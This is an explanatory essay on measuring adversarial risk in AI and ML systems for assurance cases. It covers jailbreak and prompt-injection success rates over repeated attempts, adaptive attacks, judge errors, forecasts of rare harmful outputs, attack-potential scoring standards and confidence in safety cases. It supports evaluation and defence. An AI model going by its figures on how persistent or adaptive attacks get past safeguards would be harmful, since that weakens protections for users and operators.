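In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true attack success rate of 0.5 and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the reported rates are 0.60 and 0.46. These figures imply that the judge flags 90% of harmful and 30% of harmless answers from one system, and 76% and 16% from the other. For the reported rates to be comparable, the balance between the judge's two kinds of error has to match across systems, as well as its accuracy.

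In practice, the choice of judge can change which system appears more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack that succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to a rule-based judge. According to a ChatGPT judge, it succeeded on 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. They recommend measuring the judge's errors separately for each system and each attack.

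False alarms do much more damage when a single success in k attempts is enough to count. If a model never gives a harmful answer but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its answers, independently each time, the reported rate after 100 attempts is 63%. The model would look the same as the uniform system. For large k, people should check the flagged answers before a request is counted as a success.

The requests can also be invalid. A model could comply with many of those in Chu and colleagues' list, such as one for advice on using adult dating apps, without breaking any reasonable policy. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues considered one a clear violation of the policy it was supposed to test, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. A high success rate on such requests may just mean that the model is helpful.

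### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Running 1,000 attempts at every request is expensive, so Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, predict the result from a smaller test. They assume that the q<sub>i</sub> follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fit it to the number of successes on each request. For large numbers of attempts, the share of requests that resist then shrinks as a power of the budget:

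$$1-\text{ASR}_N \approx (1-\text{ASR}_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{a}.$$

Here n is the number of attempts in the test, N is the larger number, and a comes from the fit. If 40% of requests resist 100 attempts and a is 0.3, about 20% will resist 1,000 attempts and 10% will resist 10,000. (Feng and colleagues describe a small a as a sign of rapidly growing risk, but by their own formula the risk grows faster when a is large.)

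They tested the method on 159 requests, with three attacks, two models and two judges. Its predictions for 1,000 attempts, based on 100, were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method that inserts each request's observed success rate into the formula for ASR<sub>k</sub>. The simpler method assumes that a request with no success in 100 attempts will never succeed. But if a request has a 1-in-300 chance of success per attempt, 100 attempts will usually all fail, while 1,000 attempts will include at least one success 96% of the time.

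Feng and colleagues' predictions were too low in nine of the 12 combinations, by up to six points, so an assurance case that relied on them would need a margin. A beta distribution also gives every request some chance of success, so the predicted rate always tends to 100% as attempts increase and can't show whether some requests are safe however many attempts are made.

The number of attempts allowed can change which attack looks more dangerous. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack had a lower success rate than another on single attempts but a higher one at 15 attempts. At 1,000 attempts, the first had succeeded on 93% of requests and the second on 75%.

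Feng and colleagues assume independent attempts, but real attackers can learn from each refusal. In tests of frontier models by the research institute AI4I (2026), nearly all confirmed successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's refusals. Most of these worked within one or two rounds of revision, and further rounds added little. Fixed attack templates succeeded at most 0.2% of the time in about 50,000 attempts per model. A thousand attempts with a fixed template may therefore be a weaker test than three attempts with an adaptive attack.

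### Attempt counts in system cards

Some system cards, the reports that developers publish about a model's capabilities and safety, now give attack success rates by number of attempts. VentureBeat describes the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model that newer ones have since replaced. The test concerned prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. The agent operated a computer through its graphical interface, with extended thinking on. Without safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, it was 57.1% by the 200th attempt.

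These figures imply that some attack scenarios are much harder for the attacker than others. If every scenario had a 17.8% chance of success per attempt, eight attempts would have been enough to reach 78.6%, and almost no scenario would have withstood 200, yet about 21% did. An assurance case would understate what a persistent attacker can do if it used only the 17.8%, and overstate it if it applied that rate to every scenario.

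In a restricted coding environment, the same card reports no successes in 200 attempts. If that means 200 independent attempts in total, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 1.5% on the success probability per attempt. At that rate, another 200 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

An average over attempts leaves much more uncertainty about how often repeated attacks succeed. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that an August 2026 update to OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 gave average success rates for prompt injections hidden in material that agents process. For Sol, one of the model's three versions, the rate was 3.77%. By the limits derived above, at least one of 100 independent attempts could succeed in anywhere from 4% to 98% of scenarios. OpenAI also reports that the later GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in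 its tests of attacks seeking help with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a clear improvement, but a refusal rate alone doesn't determine how many requests would succeed if the attacker kept trying.

### From a test set to a deployment

A deployed model also receives far more distinct queries than any test contains. The forecast in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* starts from the probability p of a harmful output on each test query. For some outputs, the researchers could calculate p directly from the model's word probabilities. For others, they had to sample repeatedly, which takes many more model calls. But the method in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* can estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

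The forecast then works as follows:

1. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of queries that reach each one.
3. Extend the line to the score that one query in n should reach, where n is the number of queries in deployment, and convert that score back to a probability.

On this line, −ln p shrinks by the same factor every time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the highest p in 100 queries is about e<sup>−10</sup>, or 1 in 22,000, and the highest in 1,000 is about e<sup>−8</sup>, or 1 in 3,000. The factor is 0.8, so the forecast for the highest p in a million queries is e<sup>−4.1</sup>, or about 1 in 60. The total risk can be high even if every p is low. A million queries with a p of 1 in 100,000 each would almost certainly produce at least one harmful output.

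The main experiments used up to 100,000 machine-written queries about each of 19 dangerous substances. When 900 queries were used to forecast the highest p among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the average error was a factor of about 50. If the last two figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The errors were small in absolute terms because the probabilities were tiny. In a smaller experiment, which counted any answer containing a key piece of harmful information, the average error was a factor of 1.5.

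The forecasts were too low only 34% of the time. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) attribute this tendency toward overestimation to the fitting procedure in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, which makes the line too steep on average when it uses ten scores. They warn against treating the overestimate as a safety margin, because its size depends on the test and on the shape of the model's risk scores.

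On real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast instead underestimated the highest probability of an offensive opening word for all 11 models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one set of prompts, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast for 2,050 prompts based on 250 was too low by a factor of about 60.

Rare kinds of prompt are one possible cause. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while a deployment of ten billion will contain about a hundred. The line then describes only the common prompts, and no method based only on common prompts can predict the rare ones if the two are unrelated.

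Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model instead of the forecast, fine-tuning it so that its highest risk scores lie closer to the line. In a game where the model has to keep a password secret, this reduced the average squared error about 60-fold and also made leaks much rarer. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training reduced the squared error about threefold. But training on a risk score can make it a worse measure of the real risk. The score in the password game covered only the first word of the reply, so a model could have improved its score by leaking the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this and found no leaks in 8,064 longer replies. They tested the trained models only on the kinds of prompt used in training, so the results offer little reassurance about kinds of attack that nobody has thought of.

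These forecasts assume that deployment queries resemble the test queries, so they don't cover attackers who adapt to the model. When Schwarzer and Niekum took test prompts only from the mildest family of attacks and deployment prompts from the others, the squared error more than quadrupled. They also prove that two query distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount in their highest risk scores, given a large enough deployment. A beta test with ordinary users can therefore support a forecast only for similar users.

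## Can an attack-potential rating replace a probability of attack?

A forecast based on ordinary users doesn't cover attackers, and assessors rarely have a representative sample of attackers. Security standards therefore mostly avoid estimating how likely an attack is. Instead, assessors estimate how much effort the attack would take and convert that into a points score, the attack potential. The score helps to decide which attacks a system must withstand, but it can't replace a probability because it doesn't measure how many people will try the attack or how often it works. It can also fall as soon as someone publishes a tool for the attack, even though the system hasn't changed.

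### Why standards avoid attack probabilities

The probability that someone successfully attacks a vehicle in a given year is a product of two factors:

$$\Pr[\text{successful attack}] = \Pr[\text{attempt}]\times\Pr[\text{success}\mid\text{attempt}].$$

Testers can investigate the chance that an attack succeeds, but the chance that someone attempts one depends on people, and there are few recorded attacks to estimate it from. Apruzzese and colleagues, for example, found no adversarial examples in a public database of AI incidents. Even a long record would go out of date as attackers changed their methods.

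Motives also vary and change. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) lists the motives considered in EVITA, a vehicle security project, including committing insurance fraud, gaining a reputation as a hacker, clearing the road ahead, damaging a manufacturer's name, and terrorism. For years, nobody might want to hide stop signs with stickers, and then hundreds of people might do it after one popular video.

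The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. According to *CEM:2022* (2022), the current text of the standard's evaluation method (also published as ISO/IEC 18045), it is difficult to derive a probability of attack from an attacker's motivation unless the motivation is extremely high or low. The points in an attack-potential rating therefore measure only what an attack requires. Littlewood and colleagues had also proposed measuring effort, but they wanted a probability of breach for each amount of effort, which the points don't provide.

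### How the Common Criteria score an attack

An evaluator lists the possible attacks on a product and scores each one on five factors:

- **Elapsed time** covers finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out.
- **Expertise** is general skill, such as knowing how to attack neural networks.
- **Knowledge of the product** is information about this particular design. "Restricted" information, for example, is what a developer shares under a non-disclosure agreement.
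- **Window of opportunity** is the access an attacker needs. "Easy" means less than a day of access and fewer than ten samples of the product, while "difficult" means at least a month or at least 100 samples.
- **Equipment** ranges from standard items that anyone can get to bespoke ones that are specially made, tightly controlled or very expensive.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for a week, 2 for a fortnight, 4 for a month, 7 for two months, 10 for three, 13 for four, 15 for five, 17 for six, 19 for anything longer |
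| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unnecessary or unlimited access 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10, none (the attack isn't possible) |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

The sum falls into one of five bands:

| Total | Attack potential required |
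|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic |
| 14–19 | Moderate |
| 20–24 | High |
| 25 or more | Beyond High |

A product that claims to resist attackers with High potential fails if even one attack with 21 points works, though it may still count as resistant to Moderate attackers. The result therefore depends on the cheapest working attack:

$$\text{resistance} = \min_{a\,\text{works}}\ \text{points}(a).$$

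An attack-potential rating has the same form as r(x), the distance from an image to the nearest error, but it measures effort instead of distance. It has the same weakness, because failing to find an easier attack doesn't prove that none exists.

Attack-potential points leave out how the chance of success grows with effort, as a worked example in the method shows. Users of a computer terminal choose a secret number with at least four digits, all different and not in sequence, which leaves 5,026 possibilities in the worst case. A locking feature limits an attacker to 60 guesses an hour, so finding the number takes about 42 hours on average. If users choose at random, the chance of success is 1.2% after one hour and 29% after 24 hours. The method gives this attack 1 point. These probabilities can be calculated because the number is a random secret. A fixed classifier has no such secret, so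 nobody can calculate similar probabilities for it, and an assessor often has only the points.

### From points to feasibility in ISO/SAE 21434

ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity engineering standard for road vehicles, requires a rating of attack feasibility (how easy an attack path is to carry out) on a four-step scale from very low to high. Assessors can derive this rating from attack potential. *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination*, by Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting, reprints the conversion. A total attack potential of 0–13 means high feasibility, 14–19 medium, 20–24 low, and 25 or more very low.

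ISO/SAE 21434 assigns the same points as the Common Criteria for four of the factors, but its time scale is much longer. An attack gets 0 points for up to a week, 1 for up to a month, 4 for up to six months, 10 for up to three years, and 19 beyond that. An attack that takes one expert five months, with easy access, public information and standard equipment, scores 22 under the Common Criteria, so it needs High attack potential. Under ISO/SAE 21434 it scores 11, so its feasibility is high. Because "high" means a difficult attack in the Common Criteria and an easy one in ISO/SAE 21434, a report has to name the scale.

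The standard also permits two other methods. One uses the exploitability part of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which many organisations use to grade software flaws. In the formula that Abouelnaga and Jakobs give, exploitability is

$$E = 8.22 \times V \times C \times P \times U,$$

where V depends on how remotely the attacker can act, C on the attack's complexity, P on the privileges it needs, and U on whether a user has to do something. The other method uses only the attacker's distance from the target, so an attack over the internet gets a higher rating than one that needs physical contact.

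### Scoring a sticker attack twice

Suppose an attacker wants to design stickers that make the road-sign classifier read "stop" as "speed limit 50". At first this requires an expert, seven weeks of work, camera specifications that the supplier shares only under a non-disclosure agreement, hired computing equipment and a few hours near a sign. Then someone publishes a tool that designs the stickers automatically, so a person who is proficient but not expert can do the work in three days. The assessor leaves the other factors unchanged.

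| Factor | Before: level | Common Criteria | ISO/SAE | After: level | Common Criteria | ISO/SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Seven weeks | 7 | 4 | Three days | 1 | 0 |
| Expertise | Expert | 6 | 6 | Proficient | 3 | 3 |
| Knowledge | Restricted | 3 | 3 | Restricted | 3 | 3 |
| Window | Easy | 1 | 1 | Easy | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 4 | 4 | Specialised | 4 | 4 |
| **Total** | | **21** | **18** | | **12** | **11** |

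The attack's rating drops from High to Enhanced-Basic on the Common Criteria scale, and its feasibility rises from medium to high under ISO/SAE 21434. *A Risk Assessment Framework Based on Fuzzy Logic for Automotive Systems* (Merola, Bernardeschi and Lami, 2024) reprints the standard's example risk matrix, which combines feasibility with harm. If the harm is severe, the risk rises from 4 to 5, the maximum.

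The classifier's weights don't change, so neither do its robust accuracy, probabilistic robustness or certified radii. Conversely, retraining might raise robust accuracy from 46% to 60%, but if finding a working pattern for one suitable sign still takes the tool three days, the score stays at 12.

### Three permitted methods, three answers

The other two methods rate the same attack very differently. If the assessor classes it as physical, V is 0.2 and the method based on distance gives its lowest rating. With low complexity, no privileges and no user action, E is then 0.91, near the bottom of a scale from 0.12 to 3.89. But the attacker never touches the vehicle, so an assessor could defend "adjacent" instead, which raises V to 0.62 and triples E to 2.84.

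Neither method accounts for the new tool. CVSS has a separate group of metrics for things that change over time, including easy-to-use attack kits, but the exploitability formula does not use them. Whether the published tool changes the rating therefore depends on the method. Costantino, De Vincenzi and Matteucci, in *In-depth exploration on ISO/SAE 21434 and its correlations with existing standards*, cite a study that found that the three methods are not equivalent or interchangeable. They also object that the standard sets no thresholds for action, so two companies can treat the same risk differently.

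Many companies use another scheme, HEAVENS, which leaves out elapsed time because its designers consider time secondary. Röttgermann and colleagues compared HEAVENS with the points method over all 256 combinations of the other four factors. The feasibility ratings agreed in 189 cases and never differed by more than one step. But for this comparison they set the points for elapsed time to half the sum of the other points, which assumes that time adds little information. For the sticker attack, HEAVENS gives a medium rating both before and after the tool.

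### Objections to the points

The most basic objection is that "proficient" and "expert" are ranks, and adding 3 or 6 points for them implies exchange rates that nobody has measured. An expert's skill, at 6 points, counts for slightly less than two months of work, at 7. Labour cost is also a rate multiplied by time, so hiring an expert for six months costs more than hiring one for a week, but the scale adds the same 6 points in both cases. The Common Criteria method describes its values as "not mathematically proven", allows adjustments for particular technologies, and presents the scores only as a better indication of resistance. This is a reasonable case for sorting attacks into broad bands, but it doesn't justify treating 20 points as twice the effort of 10.

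Broad bands also group together attacks that differ in difficulty. Under ISO/SAE 21434, an attack that anyone can carry out today (0 points) and one with 13 points are both rated high feasibility. Merola and colleagues propose fuzzy logic, in which an attack can belong partly to "medium" and partly to "high". Their method produces a risk value on a continuous scale, with a measure of spread around it. This smooths the jumps at the boundaries between bands, but the curves that set how far an attack belongs to each band still come from expert judgement.

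Experts can also disagree about the inputs. If one assessor thinks the published sticker tool still needs an expert, the total rises from 12 to 15 on one scale and from 11 to 14 on the other, which changes the band on both. Certification bodies settle such disputes by negotiation. Under *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, the developer, the laboratory and the certification body discuss the final score, and the certification body decides if they can't agree. The single official score doesn't record how far apart the assessors were.

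The rules for combining attacks are also crude. EVITA's method rates a choice of routes as feasible as the easiest route, and an attack that requires several steps as feasible as the hardest step. An attacker who tried ten independent routes, each with a 5% chance of success, would have a 40% chance overall, but the rule gives the ten routes the same rating as one. Two independent steps with a 10% chance each would both succeed 1% of the time, but the rule gives them the same rating as one step. The Common Criteria method includes a warning that several weaknesses with high individual scores may together deserve a lower score.

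An attack-potential rating also leaves out motive and scale. An attack on stop-sign recognition that scores 12 gets the same score whether five people or 50,000 want to carry it out. Scale is usually said to belong in the impact rating, and EVITA does rate attacks that harm several vehicles as more severe. The Common Criteria method has no impact rating, and Malacario, Persia and Di Pietro point out in *Enhancing Vulnerability Management in Cybersecurity Certification* that it assumes the maximum impact in every case. Neither method accounts for the number of attackers, which may be what a new tool changes most.

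### The case for probabilities

Bryant (2025), in *Predicting Cyber Attack Probability using Probabilistic Attack Trees*, argues that assessors should estimate probabilities after all. An attack tree has the attacker's goal at the top and the actions that lead to it underneath. In Bryant's version, every action at the bottom gets a probability, and the calculation works upwards:

- If the attacker needs every step, multiply the probabilities. In his example of an unmanned aircraft, a 1% chance of controlling a device on the data bus and a 45% chance of sending a false navigation message from it give 0.45%.
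- If any one route is enough, and the routes are independent, the probability is 1 − (1 − p<sub>1</sub>)(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)…, with one bracket for each route.

The numbers at the bottom of the tree come from historical data where possible, otherwise from a simple linear model fitted to experts' answers, or as a last resort from direct expert estimates. Bryant prefers ranges to single figures, for example 1–15% instead of 7%, and reports that with training, about 85% of people can give 90% ranges that contain the true value about 90% of the time. A simulation then propagates the ranges up the tree.

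The strongest argument for this method is that tests can show its predictions to be wrong. If assessors give many attacks a 7% chance and a third of them work in tests, the estimates were too low. A rating of "moderate" can't be checked this way because it isn't a prediction. Bryant also separates the two factors in the earlier formula. His trees estimate only the chance of success once someone has decided to attack, and he leaves the chance of an attempt to intelligence experts.

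The method still depends on scarce data. Bryant estimates the chance that a given person is a malicious insider from 83 confirmed cases in the US defence workforce between 1985 and 2017, and gets about one in a million. That matches the number of cases per person per year, so someone with access for ten years would be about ten times as likely to become a malicious insider. He multiplies the estimate by an assumed factor of ten to allow for insiders who are never caught. He also acknowledges that the method has not yet been validated on real complex systems.

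For a fixed classifier, it is also unclear what the probability means. A sticker pattern may work every time or never, in which case "7%" is a measure of the assessor's uncertainty about which is true, and ten attempts with the same pattern are not ten independent chances. The road tests described earlier could supply a number, since two of the 30 combinations had an effect. But even if we treat the combinations as a random sample, the exact 95% interval for that share runs from 0.8% to 22%. A probability can also go out of date. If a public tool offered only the two combinations that worked, the old estimate would be useless.

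### Scoring attacks on machine learning

In *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021) built a severity score specifically for attacks on machine learning systems. They asked eight experts to compare attributes of attacks in pairs, for example which of two kinds of access is harder to get, and turned the answers into weights. The experts' agreement was 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.71 between two experts. The capabilities an attacker needs got the most weight, more than the attack's success rate, so attacks that need only the model's final answers scored as the most severe.

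Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, add measured success rates. The owner of a system answers a questionnaire about a chosen attacker, such as how easily that person could alter the model's inputs. FRAME then computes a risk score for each type of attack:

1. Multiply the scores for all the conditions the attack needs, take the logarithm, and rescale the result so that the least feasible attack gets 0 and the most feasible gets 1.
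2. Multiply by the average success rate of similar attacks in published papers. This is the "likelihood".
3. Do this separately for digital and physical versions of the attack, and combine them as alternative routes.
4. Multiply by an impact score and by 10, with a maximum of 10.

Three experts gave FRAME's rankings an average of 9 out of 10 for accuracy on six real systems, ranging from an email malware filter to satellite communications. However, the experts saw the rankings before rating them, and Shapira and colleagues did not compare the scores with real attacks.

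The "likelihood" isn't a probability, because the rescaling in step 1 gives the most feasible attack on the list a 1 even if every attack on that system is very difficult. Scores from different systems therefore aren't comparable. The published success rates are also a weak point, since they would have overstated success almost eightfold in the road tests on commercial vehicles.

Unlike the points method, FRAME responds to changes in the model. In one example, Shapira and colleagues apply adversarial training to a system that scores product reviews, and the risk score for the top attack falls from 5.98 to 1.80. They multiply the old score by the attack's success rate after training, 30%. But the old score already includes the success rate before training, so the calculation counts success twice. If the rate before training was 60%, the new score should be 2.99. The ranking may still help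 an owner decide what to fix first, but the scores shouldn't appear in a claim about risk.

### How long does a rating stay valid?

Cybersecurity certificates typically last five years, according to Malacario and colleagues at Italy's national cybersecurity agency. The attack-potential points can change much faster. At a 2009 conference, Ruiz Gualda warned in *The public domain and the CEM attack potential mismatch* that real attackers were ahead of evaluation laboratories, and called for ratings that match attacks "in the street".

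The standards contain some provisions for attacks that become easier over time. When evaluators assess a product made from certified components, they have to reassess a known weakness if new technology has clearly made it much easier to exploit. ENISA's document rates the effort of inventing an attack separately from the effort of repeating it with written instructions, then adds the points for the two. Once the certification body judges that a new type of attack has been around for long enough, the time and expertise spent developing it no longer add any points. The general Common Criteria method dropped the separation in version 3.1, according to JIL's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes*, on which ENISA's document is based. The separation would suit adversarial examples, because thousands of people can print a pattern that one person designed.

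Under the Common Criteria, evaluators at the two lowest levels of vulnerability analysis are not expected to know about attacks from specific conference papers or detailed university theses. This provision fits machine learning badly, because much of the research on adversarial examples is published in such papers and theses.

The points for expertise and time can fall most easily. An attacker normally needs skill to use attack equipment well, but the Common Criteria method notes an exception for tools that other people build and distribute freely and that need little expertise. The published sticker tool is one example. Such a tool lowers an attack's points without any new weakness in the target, and so would an AI system that did an expert's work.

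Under the EU's certification scheme, a certificate holder should assess every new vulnerability that might affect the certified product, which includes calculating its attack potential. Malacario and colleagues, who cite a count of 40,704 software vulnerabilities published in 2024, consider this process time-consuming and propose estimating attack potential automatically from CVSS scores.

The points for knowledge can disappear too. If designing the sticker requires a copy of the classifier's secret weights, the attack might earn 11 points for critical information, but those points apply only while the weights stay secure on the manufacturer's network.

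An assessor can check how much of a score is likely to last by setting the points for time and expertise to zero. The original sticker attack then falls from 21 points to 8, which is rated Basic. An attack that needs a month of access to the vehicle keeps 10 points for access alone, because software can't easily replace physical presence. That score is likely to last longer, although a later attack might need less access.

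### An error rate at a stated attack potential

Biometric testing combines effort with probability. A presentation attack shows a sensor something false, such as a photograph or a silicone mask in front of a face-recognition camera. ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing defences against such attacks, has testers group the objects into types made in the same way and present each type many times. For each type s, they calculate the share of presentations that the system wrongly accepts as genuine. The reported figure for a given attack potential is the highest of these shares:

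$$\text{APCER} = \max_{s}\ \frac{\text{attacks of type } s \text{ accepted as genuine}}{\text{attacks of type } s \text{ presented}},$$

where the maximum covers the types that an attacker with that potential could make. (APCER stands for attack presentation classification error rate.) Suppose printed photographs fool the system 1% of the time and video replays 4%, both at Basic potential, while silicone masks need Moderate potential and succeed 30% of the time. The system's error rate is then 4% at Basic and 30% at Moderate. The average over all three types, about 12%, would describe only an attacker who picked a type at random. Testers also report how often the system rejects genuine users, because a system that rejected everyone would have a perfect APCER.

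The same design would work for road signs. Testers could treat each way of making stickers as a type, drive past many signs with each, and report the worst misreading rate at each attack potential. Suppose the stickers in the earlier example cause a misreading on 40% of drives, while the worst of the easier attacks causes one on 4%. The worst misreading rate at Enhanced-Basic potential then rises from 4% before the public tool to 40% afterwards. The testers don't have to repeat any drives to update the figure, because only the effort rating of the stickers has changed.

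The maximum covers only the tested types, so it can miss a worse one. Each rate also has sampling error. If one type of sticker causes no misreadings in 150 independent drives, its true rate could still be as high as 2% by the 3/n rule.

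## How should each quantity be written into an assurance case?

Suppose a claim that stickers cause a misreading on at most 2% of drives is based on 150 test drives with no misreadings. The 2% is a failure probability and is part of the claim. The 95% behind the 3/n rule is a statistical confidence level, which means that if testers repeated the whole experiment many times, bounds calculated this way would be too low at most 5% of the time. The assessor's degree of belief that the claim is true is a third number. It might be only 70% if all the drives took place in dry weather, because the 95% assumes that the test drives resemble the drives in the claim.

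More testing doesn't raise all three. After 1,500 dry drives without a misreading, the upper bound on the chance of a misreading per drive falls to 0.2% at the same 95% confidence, but the assessor has learned nothing about wet roads.

In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) distinguish internal probabilities, which are part of the claim, from external ones, which express the assessor's belief in the claim. They suggest that an external assessment is redundant for a claim such as "95% confidence that reliability is better than x". That is true if the 95% already accounts for every doubt, but a confidence level calculated from test counts leaves out doubts about the tests.

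These doubts can matter more than the failure probability itself. Bloomfield and Rushby combine the two in a formula for overall risk:

$$R = P_{\text{ok}}\,R_{\text{ok}} + (1-P_{\text{ok}})\,R_{\neg\text{ok}}.$$

Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that an argument is right (P<sub>ok</sub>). If it is right, the probability of a misreading is 1 in 100,000 (R<sub>ok</sub>). Without the argument, that probability could be 1 in 100 (R<sub>¬ok</sub>). The overall probability is then about 1 in 2,000, and 98% of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. Improving the classifier so that R<sub>ok</sub> falls to 1 in a million would barely change the overall probability.

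### Belief in Assurance 2.0

Assurance 2.0 is Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and judging assurance cases. Assessors first check that the narrower claims in each step logically establish the broader one. A side-claim states any extra condition the step needs, such as "the test images resemble the city's signs". Assessors then look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt some part of the case. The developers have to refute each defeater, change the case, or show that the remaining risk is negligible. Assessors attach numbers to their beliefs only after both checks are complete.

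*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes three types of defeater. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as a misread sign. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as some test images also being in the training data. An undercutting defeater is a reason that the evidence, even if sound, does not support the claim.

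How beliefs combine depends on how the supporting claims are related. If two kinds of evidence support the same claim independently, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the doubts. Beliefs of 95% and 90% leave doubts of 5% and 10%, which multiply to 0.5%, so the combined belief is 99.5%. If one kind of evidence adds nothing to the other, the combined belief is the higher of the two, 95%. A CLEVER score and a failed PGD attack are closer to this second case, since gradient masking can make a model look more robust than it is on both.

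The multiplication can also overstate belief when the evidence is independent, because each percentage already includes the assessor's initial belief. If that was 80%, Bayes' theorem gives a combined belief of 97.7%, which leaves 2.3% doubt instead of 0.5%.

### Why belief is hard to quantify for frontier AI

Barrett and colleagues applied an earlier version of the method to part of a safety case about the misuse of a frontier AI system for cyberattacks. One of the case's claims is that the system will be offline within seven days of a new kind of attack. For this to happen, monitoring must detect the attack within one day, staff must then update the safety case within five days, and the operator must then shut the system down within one more day.

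This fragment needs seven numbers, one for the evidence behind each of the three steps and four for side-claims. With illustrative values between 60% and 90%, multiplying them gives a belief of 17%. Adding up the doubts, which is more cautious, gives a belief of zero. To reach 95% by either method, each of the seven numbers would have to be about 99.3%. In an argument with 50 such numbers, each would have to be about 99.9% to reach 95% by multiplication.

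Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either calculation for general use, but they conclude that multiplication is exactly right here, because each step depends on the ones before it. The low result therefore comes from the inputs and the structure of the argument, and a better formula wouldn't raise it.

The inputs are also mostly judgements, since there is little or no data on novel attacks. Barrett and colleagues tried a panel of language models in place of human experts, which makes the estimates easier to reproduce, though they can still be consistently wrong. Barrett and colleagues also cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom only one had a positive view of quantifying confidence and 13 had negative views.

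They conclude that the numbers are useful for comparisons but not as absolute values. In their example, refuting a doubt about the monitoring would raise the belief from 17% to 25%, while refuting one about the shutdown would raise it only to 20%, so the monitoring doubt deserves attention first. They also note that putting a probability inside the claim avoids part of the problem. "The probability of harm above this level is at most 1%" is a weaker claim than "there is no risk" and may deserve a much stronger belief.

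### Building a reliability claim from cells

For a classifier, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, show how to build such a claim from local robustness tests. Their quantity is the probability of misclassification per random input, λ, which is the classifier's version of a probability of failure on demand. They divide the input space into m cells and write

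$$\lambda = \int I\{x\text{ is misclassified}\}\,\text{Op}(x)\,dx = \sum_{i=1}^{m}\text{Op}_i\,\lambda_i.$$

Op(x) is the operational profile, Op<sub>i</sub> is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λ<sub>i</sub> is the probability of an error if it does. The sum is a weighted average, like the misreading rates in the earlier two-town example, with cells in place of wet and dry weather.

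The method has four steps:

1. Make the cells so small that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct label. Dong and colleagues choose the size from the smallest distances between data points with different labels.
2. Estimate the probability of each cell by kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on every collected data point and adds up the bumps.
3. Find each cell's correct label and estimate the error probability by random sampling. A cell with data points takes their label. If their labels conflict, the error probability is set to 1. An empty cell takes the label that the classifier itself gives most often there.
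4. Multiply the two estimates for each cell, add up the products, and use the variances to calculate an upper bound.

Dong and colleagues tried this on three artificial datasets whose inputs are points in a square. The first, from a Siemens Mobility challenge, needed 62,500 cells.

| Dataset | Error on test points | Estimated λ | 97.5% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens Mobility challenge | 1.80% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
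| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.525% | 0.525% |

If the test points follow the operational profile, their error rate directly estimates λ, so upper bounds this far below it are worrying. Empty cells are a likely reason. If the classifier is wrong throughout an empty cell, the vote makes its wrong answer the "correct" label, and the cell's error probability is calculated as zero. The gap is widest for the sparse data, which would leave the most cells empty.

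The bounds also look too narrow. The paper lists a variance of 0.000004 for the first dataset, and its formula then gives an upper bound of 0.88%. The printed bound is right only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation.

### From points to photographs

The space of possible images has far too many cells to examine, so Dong and colleagues use a neural network to compress each image to between 8 and 16 numbers. They estimate the profile in that smaller space, test neighbourhoods around a sample of the collected images, and average the error probabilities, giving more weight to images from denser parts of the profile.

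For CIFAR-10, with neighbourhoods of L<sub>∞</sub> radius 0.1, λ was 31.5% with ordinary training and 9.7% with adversarial training. For handwritten digits, with a radius of 0.3, λ was 0.047% with ordinary training and 0.018% with adversarial training.

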